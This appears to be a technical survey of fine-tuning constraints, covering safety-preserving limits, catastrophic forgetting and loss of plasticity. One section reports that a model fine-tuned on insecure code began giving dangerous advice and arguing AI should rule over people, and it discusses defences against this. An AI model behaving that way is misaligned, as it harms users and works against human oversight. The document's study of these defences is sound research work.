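The bounds above, and most of the penalties, control safety on average. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, object that the average can look acceptable even when the model becomes much less safe on a few requests. They measure the damage to each safety example as the drop in the log probability of its safe answer. Suppose the damage is 3 on 3% of the examples, which makes those safe answers about 20 times less likely, and zero on the rest. The average is 0.09, so a limit of 0.1 would allow this damage.

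An overall attack success rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The 4.6% that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 corresponds to about 15 of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. Those failures could be occasional lapses spread across the 11 categories, or they could all fall in one. A category has 30 requests on average, so in the second case the model would have lost about half its refusals on that subject.

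Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint, which allows the damage from fine-tuning to exceed a threshold τ on at most a fraction α of the safety examples. In their main experiments, α is 5% and τ is 0.1, which corresponds to a safe answer becoming about 10% less likely.

Gradient methods can't work with a count directly, because it jumps when an example crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. The method replaces each count of 0 or 1 with a ramp that is never smaller:

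max(1 + 10 × (damage − τ), 0)

With τ = 0.1, this simplifies to ten times the damage, or zero if the safe answer has become more likely. Keeping the average ramp below 5% then means keeping the average damage below 0.005, counting improvements as zero. So the method does control an average, but strictly enough that no more than 5% of examples can exceed the threshold. This is stricter than the original chance constraint. In the example above, at most 0.17% of the safety examples could suffer damage of 3, while the chance constraint would allow 5%. The stricter limit gives more protection against the worst cases but leaves the model less room to learn.

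At each update, the method checks whether the step that the task calls for would push the constraint towards its limit too quickly. If so, it subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to keep the change within bounds. Otherwise the step goes ahead unchanged, whereas a KL penalty affects every update. The guarantee holds for exact gradients, but in practice the program estimates them from small samples, so violations can occur. The paper suggests an extra safety margin to make them rarer.

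In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, using three tasks in which half the training data was harmful, the method reportedly did consistently better than the existing defences it was compared with. The method needs a set of safety examples during fine-tuning, and its constraint covers only the kinds of request in that set.

### Narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly

Fine-tuning can do damage that has little to do with refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked open questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should rule over people. On a selected set of questions,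 it did so about a fifth of the time.

Training on the same answers did not have this effect when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. One explanation is that a general disposition to harm the user most easily accounts for insecure code given without such a reason, and that training strengthens this disposition instead of a habit confined to code.

The models trained on insecure code still refused many openly harmful requests, so a limit that protects refusal words may fail to prevent the problem. The code examples contain no openly harmful requests, so a risk predictor trained on such requests might rate them as safe.

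A KL penalty can reduce emergent misalignment by limiting all change, but if the training program computes it only on the programming examples, it measures changes in other behaviour only indirectly. A related defence penalises changes in the network's internal features. Both can also slow learning that is wanted. The KL penalty did this to the smaller of Ackermann and colleagues' two models when a rule checked its maths answers.

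In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour they contain, such as writing code with security holes. The answer is then what the user wanted, as when someone requests insecure code for a security class, so training on it is less likely to make the model harmful in general. The developer removes the instruction after training. This method requires the developer to know what is wrong with the data before writing the instruction.

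Researchers at Anthropic found directions in a model's internal activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice. They add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The one-weight model shows why this can work. Suppose the output is w + v, the target output is 1, and w starts at 0. Without v, w must move to 1. With v = 0.8, w needs to move only to 0.2, so the output is 0.2 once v is removed. The method reduces the pressure on the weights to change in one direction without restricting changes in others. If a harmless skill depends on the same direction, the model will learn less of that too.

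David Kaczér and colleagues compared several of these defences, including a KL penalty, a penalty on feature distance, steering with a persona vector and mixing in ordinary instruction data. They tested whether each one prevented broad misalignment, kept the answers coherent and still let the model learn harmless tasks. Mixing in data gave the best overall results when they chose the examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that mixed-in examples restrict learning less than a distance limit does. However, choosing examples this way requires having a misaligned model first.

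## Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

When a network trains on something new, it can lose not only its refusals but also facts, languages and the ability to play certain games well. A single limit on all the weights protects these skills only crudely, because an old skill depends heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others.

### A separate resistance for each weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives each weight its own resistance to change. After the network has learned task A, EWC stores the weights and estimates how important each one is to that task. While the network learns task B, training minimises:

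loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × F × (w − w_old)²

The sum runs over all the weights, F is a weight's importance, and λ sets the overall strength. The group compares each term to a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

Take a single weight, and let its loss on task B be ½a(w − w_new)², where w_new is the best value for B and a is the curvature. The slope of the total is a(w − w_new) + λF(w − w_old). Setting it to zero gives:

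w = (a × w_new + λF × w_old)/(a + λF)

With a = λ = 1, a weight of importance 100 moves about 1% of the way to its new value, and one of importance 0.01 moves about 99% of the way. Under a uniform limit that gave both an importance of 1, each would move halfway. The first might then move far enough to ruin the old skill, and the second might move too little for the system to learn the new skill well.

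EWC takes F from the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log probability of the network's answers. For the model that answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the Fisher information is the probability of "yes" times the probability of "no", which is 0.25 at w = 0 and 0.0025 at w = 6. For small changes, ½F(w − w_old)² is close to the KL divergence between the old and new answers. EWC therefore approximates a KL penalty on the old task, without needing the old data during later training.

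The approximation can fail badly far from the old weights. Moving w from 6 to −6 turns a nearly certain "yes" into a nearly certain "no". The KL divergence is about 6, but the EWC formula gives 0.18. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs that the approximation also underestimated the effect of changes in a network that played the Atari game Breakout. They added noise only where, according to the Fisher information, changes would not affect the output, and the score still fell.

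### Digits, games and missing labels

The group first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each task, they applied a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Pulling every weight equally toward its old value preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but prevented it from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned both, and its error rate grew only modestly over a longer sequence of tasks.

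In the second test, a program played ten Atari games in turn and returned to each several times. A total score of 10 meant at least human level in every game, and 0 meant random play. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with EWC the program learned to play several games. The program also had a module that identified the current game, separate short-term buffers for the games, and a few parameters reserved for each one, so EWC was not the only protection. Giving the program each game's identity improved the score only modestly.

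Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* in a paper of the same title. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, but also found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

New tasks should become harder to learn with EWC as the number of tasks grows, because each task adds its own penalty for changing the weights. If nine earlier tasks and a new one each give a weight an importance of 1, the new task can move that weight only a tenth of the way from the average of its old values to the value that suits the new task best. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that EWC also had difficulty maintaining performance on old tasks as their number grew, and attributes this to saturated weights.

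EWC can also fail completely when nobody tells the network which task an image belongs to. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias showed this in 2019 by training a network on five tasks of two digits each, one after another, and then testing it on all ten digits.

| What the network had to decide | No protection | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two digits, with the pair given | 87% | 99% |
| First or second digit of its pair, with the pair unknown | 59% | 64% |
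| Which of all ten digits | 20% | 20% |

A network that recognised only the last two digits would score 20%. While it trains on 8s and 9s, the data contain no other digits, so it can lower its loss by favouring those two answers for every image. Protecting old weights cannot teach the network to tell a 3 from an 8 if it never sees them in the same task.

### Large changes in harmless directions

EWC treats each weight separately, although a layer's output depends on combinations of weights. Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and the inputs were always equal in the old task. If both inputs are 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 5. Raising the first weight by 100 and lowering the second by 100 leaves the output at 5, while raising both by 0.1 changes it to 5.2. The larger change has no effect on the old task, but it raises the output from 2 to 102 in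 a new task where the first input is 1 and the second is 0.

Null-space methods use this freedom by restricting the direction of an update. In practice, old inputs rarely leave a direction completely unused. If the two inputs above were sometimes 1.01 and 0.99, the change of 100 would shift the old output by 2. The size of the update therefore usually has to be limited as well.

Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, combine the two in a method called NESS. It collects the inputs that each layer received in earlier tasks and finds the directions in which those inputs were weakest. It then writes the change to the layer's weights as a product UV. The matrix U contains only the weak directions and stays fixed, while training adjusts V. For any old input, the change in the layer's output is at most:

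ε₁ × ‖I‖ × ‖V‖

Here ‖I‖ is the overall size of the old inputs and ε₁ is the threshold for calling a direction weak, usually 0.001 or 0.0005. With ε₁ = 0.001 and ‖I‖ = 100, a V of size 5 can change an old output by at most 0.5. The method keeps V small with weight decay, which pulls it towards zero.

The bound applies to one layer and one new task, so small changes can still add up across layers and tasks. A layer can also run out of free input directions. If it has 512 and each task occupies another 50, only 12 are free after ten tasks.

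Pham and colleagues compared NESS with published results for EWC and several other methods that restrict the directions in which a network's weights can change. Each cell below shows the average accuracy on a task just after the network learned it, followed by the average at the end of the sequence. The first figure is calculated from the published averages for final accuracy and forgetting.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | MiniImageNet, 20 tasks |
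|---|---|---|
| EWC | 70.7% → 68.9% | 63.4% → 52.0% |
| SGP | 77.1% → 76.0% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| TRGP | 75.2% → 75.2% | 63.9% → 62.7% |
| DFGP | 74.7% → 73.8% | 69.1% → 68.6% |
| NESS | 72.4% → 72.5% | 63.3% → 63.7% |

On MiniImageNet, EWC and NESS learned new tasks about equally well, but EWC then lost more than 11 points to forgetting. NESS forgot nothing on average, yet SGP on CIFAR-100 and DFGP on MiniImageNet finished well ahead of it because they learned each task better in the first place. A little forgetting can be worth accepting if it lets the network learn new tasks better. If the threshold in NESS is too high, the network forgets almost as much as with no limit, and if it is too low, the network struggles to learn new tasks. Every task had its own output layer, so these tests did not cover cases where task labels are missing.

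### Training on a language model's own answers

Both EWC and NESS need information about the old tasks, but a language model has too many earlier skills to list, let alone to measure weight by weight. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that the new task alone is enough to predict how much a model will forget, and that the best predictor is the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task's prompts.

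Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect the trade-off between new and old skills, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Supervised models gained new skill but scored substantially worse on the old benchmarks, while models trained with reinforcement learning kept their earlier scores almost unchanged.

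To find out why, the group ran a smaller experiment with about 500 runs per method. A small network first learned from images of digits and of clothing, then was trained only to decide whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. The group measured forgetting on the clothing images.

Suppose the network is shown a 4 and any even digit counts as a correct answer. It gives "4" a probability of 40%, "0" and "8" 20% each, and the odd digits 20% in total. The closest policy that is always correct drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the rest, so "4" gets 50% and "0" and "8" get 25% each. Its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.22. Supervised labels that are always "0" for an even digit are just as correct, but learning them fully raises the divergence to 1.61.

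Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closer to the original model because it strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, roughly in proportion to how often the model gives them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct policy under certain conditions, but neural networks generally do not meet those conditions.

A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment (an R² of 0.96) and 71% in the language models. The order of the two distributions made little difference. In the digit experiment, the divergence of the old policy from the new gave 0.96 and the reverse gave 0.93. Other measures did much worse:

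| Measure of change | R² in the digit experiment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old from new | 0.96 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (straight-line distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The third measure is close to the quantity that EWC penalises. EWC may still help, because its penalty can keep the weights in the region where its approximation holds. But the result suggests that a limit on weight change is a poor guide to forgetting once the weights have moved far.

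The group also made supervised labels from the closest correct policy, and a network trained on them forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A network trained on answers from a finished reinforcement-learning model did about as well as that model. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers the network trains on, and supervised training can match it with suitable data. For a real language task, though, nobody can calculate the closest correct policy in advance.

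### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested each model on the other tasks, maths and two sets of safety prompts. For the two larger models, the table shows the gain on the target task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

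| Target task | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On instruction following, reinforcement learning improved the models less than supervised training did, where the supervised answers came from a much larger model. Removing the KL penalty usually did not affect forgetting, except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training but did not give it the same advantage as reinforcement learning, because the model then failed to reach the target score even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

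Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL divergence explains forgetting. Across 18 runs with the two smaller models, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. Squaring this figure to put it on the same scale as Shenfeld and colleagues' R² gives about 0.27, so a straight line through these runs would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

Much of the gap probably comes from pooling the three tasks. Divergences were far higher on Countdown than on the other two, reaching 1,255 for one model that lost 24 points elsewhere. A model trained on general knowledge lost 35 points at a divergence of only 39. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two. The scale of divergence evidently depends on the task, so a limit that is safe for one task may be far too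 loose for another.

Even within a task, KL divergence mainly separates reinforcement learning from supervised training. The 18 runs included two kinds of supervised training, one on a larger model's answers and one on the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons of the two, the model with the larger divergence had forgotten less. Some of this may be noise, because each estimate used only 100 examples and each task had only six runs. But it is a reason to doubt that KL divergence would reliably rank supervised methods by how much they forget.

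The smaller Llama lost 35 points on other tasks after learning general knowledge from the original model's own correct answers. This is also a puzzle for the theory, because those answers come from the closest correct policy and learning from them should barely change the model. One likely explanation is that the program sampled at most five answers per question and trained on them repeatedly, so the model could learn those particular answers and drift away from the wider distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting, and took less computation than generating them at every update, as reinforcement learning does.

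Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. In a simplified simulation, Chen and colleagues represented the old and new skills as two peaks in a probability distribution. When the model's starting guess for the new peak was close to the right place, reinforcement learning moved it there without disturbing the old peak. As they increased the distance, training began to damage the old peak. Learning a skill that is very different from anything the model can already do may therefore cause it to forget old ones.

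Neither study settles what happens in the largest systems. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in supervised training of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger models started with better general skills. Kimi K2 has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

### Small adapters and sparse memories

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits learning by restricting the form of the weight change. It freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to about 131,000. The layer's response can then change along at most 16 directions of its input, though the change along each can be large.

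Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and maths and measured forgetting on tests of general reasoning. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved about 26% of a set of programming problems. The best LoRA model, at a rank of 256, solved about 22%, roughly what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. The changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow, which may explain the difference.

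In many of these experiments, LoRA and full fine-tuning seemed to follow the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones, with LoRA learning less and forgetting less. LoRA had a clearer advantage in some shorter runs on programming instructions, where it matched full fine-tuning on the new task and forgot less. A low rank is most useful when the new skill needs only a small change.

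Meta's sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues published in 2025, chooses which parameters to update based on the new data. It requires a model with a memory layer, a large table from which the model looks up only a few entries for each token. The method updates only the entries that the model uses often on the new text and rarely on ordinary pretraining text.

The group taught a model of about 1.3 billion parameters new facts and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, though the model learned the new facts about equally well each time. Sparse memory fine-tuning suits facts because each one can occupy a few entries of its own. It may work less well for a skill such as writing in a new style, which affects almost every word. A developer also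 has to build the memory layer into the model before fine-tuning.

*Attractor Patch Networks* (Shashank, 2026) tests a similar idea on a small model that predicts Shakespeare's text letter by letter. Each letter activates 4 of 256 small sets of parameters, and later training updates only the active sets. After training on new text, the model's perplexity (lower is better) on the old text was 11.1, compared with 29.4 for an ordinary network that updated all its weights. But the ordinary network also did worse on the new text (17.8 against 6.4). Unrestricted training should normally fit new text well, so the ordinary network's settings, perhaps the learning rate, were probably poor. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that updating only the active sets reduces forgetting.

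### Raising the learning rate again

These methods suit limited additions to what a model knows. To teach it a new language or bring it up to date with several years of text, developers continue pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens. The learning rate is so low by the end of the original run that they have to raise it again, which risks making the model forget what it learned earlier. The model's loss can rise at first even on the kind of text it trained on before.

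Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can raise the learning rate and retain old knowledge if they replay old data. They warmed the learning rate up again, lowered it over the new run, and replaced part of the new text with text from the original run. For a model with 405 million parameters, replacing 5% of the new text was enough to come close to the results of retraining from scratch on all the data when both datasets were English. When the new text was German, 25% was enough. With two English datasets of 300 billion tokens each, updating the model took half as much computing as retraining it. The English result also held for a model with 10 billion parameters.

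The one-weight model shows how a small share of old data can offer strong protection. Let 5% of the examples have their lowest loss at w_old with curvature b, and the other 95% at w_new with curvature 1. The weight then moves this fraction of the way to w_new:

0.95/(0.95 + 0.05b)

The weight moves almost the whole way if the old task hardly depends on it (b = 0.01), but only 16% of the way if b = 100. Replay therefore resists change most where change would do the most damage, as EWC does. Replay also measures the old loss at the current weights, so it doesn't need an approximation that fails when the weights move far. Because old and new examples appear together, the network can also learn to tell them apart, which it could not learn from EWC in the test with ten digits.

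Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected to replay because the amount of stored data would grow with the number of tasks. Ibrahim's results suggest that a small sample can be enough for one update, but over a long series of updates, each source's share of that sample would shrink as the number of sources grew.

Each increase in the learning rate risks more forgetting, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested schedules that hold the rate constant for most of training and lower it only to produce a finished model. The next round can then start from a copy saved before the rate fell. Kimi K2 was trained on this kind of schedule, so its developers could in principle do this. People who download only the finished model cannot. They also seldom have the original training text to replay, so they usually have to use similar public text, which may not cover some of the skills they want to keep.

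## Networks that stop being able to learn

Raising the learning rate helps a finished model learn only if its weights still respond well to new data. After long training they may not, because networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. This problem is separate from forgetting, since a network may forget everything and still learn the next task perfectly, or remember its old tasks and fail to learn the next one.

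Loss of plasticity matters for safety because correcting a network requires it to learn something new. If the network has lost its plasticity, loosening a limit on its updates may not be enough for it to learn the correction.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured plasticity with a long series of equally difficult tasks. They drew pairs of classes, such as cats and houses, from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, and trained a small network to tell each pair apart. For each pair, the network trained for 3,000 updates on 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 new ones. It kept its weights from one pair to the next, except those leading into the two output units, which the researchers reset to zero. They never retested old pairs, so forgetting could not lower the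 score.

According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), a preprint of the same work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The outcome was poor at every learning rate:

| Learning rate | Early tasks | By the 2,000th task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Training diverged after a few tasks | – |
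| 0.01 | Best of all on the first two tasks, then falling | Below the linear network |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | Rising at first, then falling | Slightly above the linear network |

A smaller learning rate therefore delayed the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it. A rate close enough to zero would presumably keep the network plastic, but only because it would learn almost nothing.

The group found the same pattern over 800 tasks with shuffled handwritten digits. Small networks lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Accuracy also fell across tasks when the shuffle changed only once every million images.

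In another test, an image classifier received new classes five at a time while it kept training on all the old ones. Its earlier learning helped at first, and up to about 40 classes it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. By 100 classes the earlier learning hurt, and the classifier's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

### The ant that could no longer walk

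Dohare and colleagues also trained the simulated Ant robot with PPO, keeping the floor's friction constant for 50 million steps. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, before the collapse would show. The group attributes the collapse to the network forgetting a good way of walking and also losing the ability to learn one again.

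When the friction changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Part of the problem was the Adam optimizer, whose usual settings let a sudden large gradient produce a step about three times the learning rate. The group gave Adam's two running averages, of the gradient and of its square, the same decay of 0.99. The square of an average can never exceed the average of the squares, so with equal decays no weight can move by more than the learning rate in one update. The robot did much better with this tighter limit, but it still lost plasticity after the first two changes.

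How badly PPO fails depends on the setup. In the streaming experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, friction alternated between two levels, and PPO did not collapse. Dohare and colleagues drew each new friction at random from a range whose maximum was 100 times its minimum.

### Dead units and lost variety

The learning rule stays the same throughout training, so the cause of a network's lost ability to learn must be in its weights. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied this loss in the networks that learned shuffled digits.

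Some units died, meaning that they output zero for every example. The networks used a common type of unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, a small change to the unit's weights has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, about 60% died early in training.

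The remaining units also became more alike. The group measured this with the effective rank, which counts a layer's independent features but gives weak ones less weight. Four equally strong features have an effective rank of 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the total strength and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2. A network with a low effective rank starts the next task with little variety in its features to build on.

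Finally, the weights grew. Large weights can make the curvature of the loss much higher in some directions than in others, which slows learning in the directions where the curvature is low.

These findings don't prove what causes the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse, but all three measures stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

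### How growing weights slow learning

Growing weights have a different effect in a network with normalised layers. Normalisation rescales a layer's signals to a standard size, so doubling all the weights that feed into the layer doesn't change its output. If the weights are pictured as a single arrow, only its direction affects the output.

If the arrow has length 5 and an update moves its tip by 0.5 at a right angle, the arrow turns by 5.7 degrees. If its length were 10, the same update would turn it by 2.9 degrees. Doubling the weights therefore halves the size of the update relative to them, and roughly halves its effect on the output.

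Training itself makes the arrow longer. Stretching it does not change the loss, so the gradient always points at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of length s then adds s² to the squared length. With steps of 0.5, the arrow grows like this:

| Updates so far | Length of the arrow | Turn caused by the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.7° |
| 300 | 10 | 2.9° |
| 1,500 | 20 | 1.4° |

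After 1,500 updates, each new update changes the network about a quarter as much as at the start, even though the learning rate is the same. The growing weights limit how much each step changes the network, although no engineer chose that limit. The table assumes steps of constant length, which is roughly what Adam produces. With plain gradient descent, doubling the weights also halves the gradient, so each update changes the direction of the weights only a quarter as much.

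Like a decaying learning rate, this hidden slowdown can help while the task stays the same but becomes a problem when the task changes. Weight decay counteracts it by keeping the weights small. If every update in the example also shrank the arrow by 0.5%, its length would stay at about 5. Weight decay therefore keeps updates effective in a normalised network, although it may look like an extra restriction on learning.

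Clare Lyle and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in 2024, called Normalize-and-Project. It adds normalisation layers and rescales the weights to a fixed length during training, so that the learning rate again determines how much each update changes the network. It does not protect old skills, which training keeps overwriting at the same pace unless the engineer lowers the learning rate.

Normalisation without such control has had mixed results. In Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment, it improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later fell more sharply than it did without normalisation. Layer normalisation helped the simulated quadruped adapt to two of its three changes, but that experiment lasted only 2 million steps, perhaps too few for a later decline to appear.

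### Pulling weights back and replacing units

Keeping the weights small helps in many networks, whether or not they have normalised layers. On the ImageNet pairs, a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well for the walking robots. Only a strong penalty prevented the decline, but it also made the weights too small for the robot to stick to a good way of walking.

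A variant called L2 Init pulls each weight towards its random starting value instead of zero, whereas elastic weight consolidation pulls weights towards the values that worked for an old task. L2 Init therefore preserves the network's original ability to learn but weakens any old skill that the current data do not reinforce.

Shrink and Perturb reduces all the weights and adds random noise, which can bring dead units back to life. Dohare and colleagues applied it at every update, and on the digits it removed nearly all the loss of plasticity. Too much noise made the loss much worse, however, and too little had no effect. Han and colleagues used a version that acts only when new data arrive:

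θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

θ₀ denotes the initial weights. When λ = 0.8, which was often the best value in tuning, only a fifth of each learned weight remains.

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed, replaces individual units instead. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. From time to time, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit cannot affect the network's output before it has learned something. It also protects new units from replacement for a while, because they would otherwise score lowest.

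The method rarely replaces units. In the test with growing numbers of image classes, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs. Combined with a weak L2 penalty, it kept the Ant robot improving for all 50 million steps.

Continual backpropagation can still cause forgetting, because the score reflects only current data. If a unit matters for an old task but is idle during the new one, the method may replace it. The group suggests a score that accounts for how useful units were in the past, but has not tested one.

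### FIRE

Shrink and Perturb needs careful tuning, because a weak reset leaves the network unable to learn and a strong one erases what it knows. FIRE, the method that Han and colleagues published in 2026, looks for the smallest change that makes the weights a good starting point again. For each weight matrix W, it solves:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖², subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The first part keeps the new matrix W̃ as close as possible to the old matrix W. The condition requires W̃ to pass on signals from all directions with equal strength. The solution is W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). The group proves, under simplifying assumptions, that weights that nearly meet this condition limit how sharply the loss curves, keep units from going dormant and preserve a variety of features.

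Suppose a layer multiplies one feature by 4 and another by 0.25, so the second is 16 times weaker. FIRE sets both factors to 1, and the squared distance between the old and new weights is 9.6. Swapping the two features would satisfy the condition equally well, but the squared distance would be 18.1, and the later layers would receive each feature in the other's place.

Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation for large matrices, so FIRE approximates it by repeated multiplication. In the basic version, each round replaces a factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. On one image classifier, the whole procedure took 0.06 seconds and 55 megabytes of memory, compared with 69 seconds and 2,834 megabytes for DASH, a rival method that uses the data to decide which weights to shrink.

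The group tested FIRE on three kinds of learning:

- Three image classifiers trained on a tenth of their data for 1,000 passes, then on all of it for 100. FIRE gave the best results on two of them. On the third, a transformer, DASH did better and Shrink and Perturb about as well. When data arrived in ten stages, accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset or use of DASH, but barely at all after FIRE.
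- A language model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of those and other web text. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the untreated model did in the second. FIRE gave good results even after 60,000 updates of the first stage, and without tuning it outperformed a tuned Shrink and Perturb.
- Three Atari games and three tasks for a simulated humanoid, with one reset halfway through training. FIRE outperformed Shrink and Perturb on all three games. It outperformed a full reset on one game and was competitive on the other two. On the humanoid tasks, Shrink and Perturb was competitive with FIRE.

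Continual backpropagation did poorly in Han and colleagues' image tests, although it had eliminated the loss of plasticity in a similar experiment by Dohare and colleagues. Dohare and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, while Han and colleagues used Adam and unaltered images. Replacing dead units helps a network fit new data but may do less to help it generalise to images it has not seen.

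### Gaining plasticity without losing skills

Plasticity and retention do not trade off one for one, since a network can lose both at once. In the collapse of the Ant robot, the network lost both a skill and the ability to relearn it. The remedies also differ in how much they erase. On the 5,000th ImageNet pair, a network with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125. Both could learn the task, but the first had kept useful features from earlier tasks.

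A full reset is the extreme case, because it restores all the plasticity of a new network but erases everything the network has learned. This can work for a game-playing program with a large replay buffer, which can relearn from its stored experience. When Han and colleagues reset their language model, it did worse than the untreated model, even though the untreated model had lost plasticity. A robot that learns without stored experience would have to learn everything again from new experience.

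These experiments give less evidence about whether a network keeps old skills that no longer appear in the data. Han and colleagues assume that the network can still train on its old data, so by retention they mainly mean a head start on the new data. The ImageNet test almost never repeats a pair of classes. FIRE or continual backpropagation may therefore preserve features that are useful for new tasks while erasing, say, a refusal that is never needed in the new data.

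### Language models after long training

Most of the networks in this research were small and learned from images or games. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. Each model read 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The models went through up to 48 of these cycles, with new text each time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

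At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually all of them got worse at it. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The group fitted a formula to the point where each model began to decline:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by only about 77%. With the unrounded exponent, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. For 70 billion parameters it would give about 60 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. That last figure is little more than a guess, because such a model is more than 200 times larger than any the group trained.

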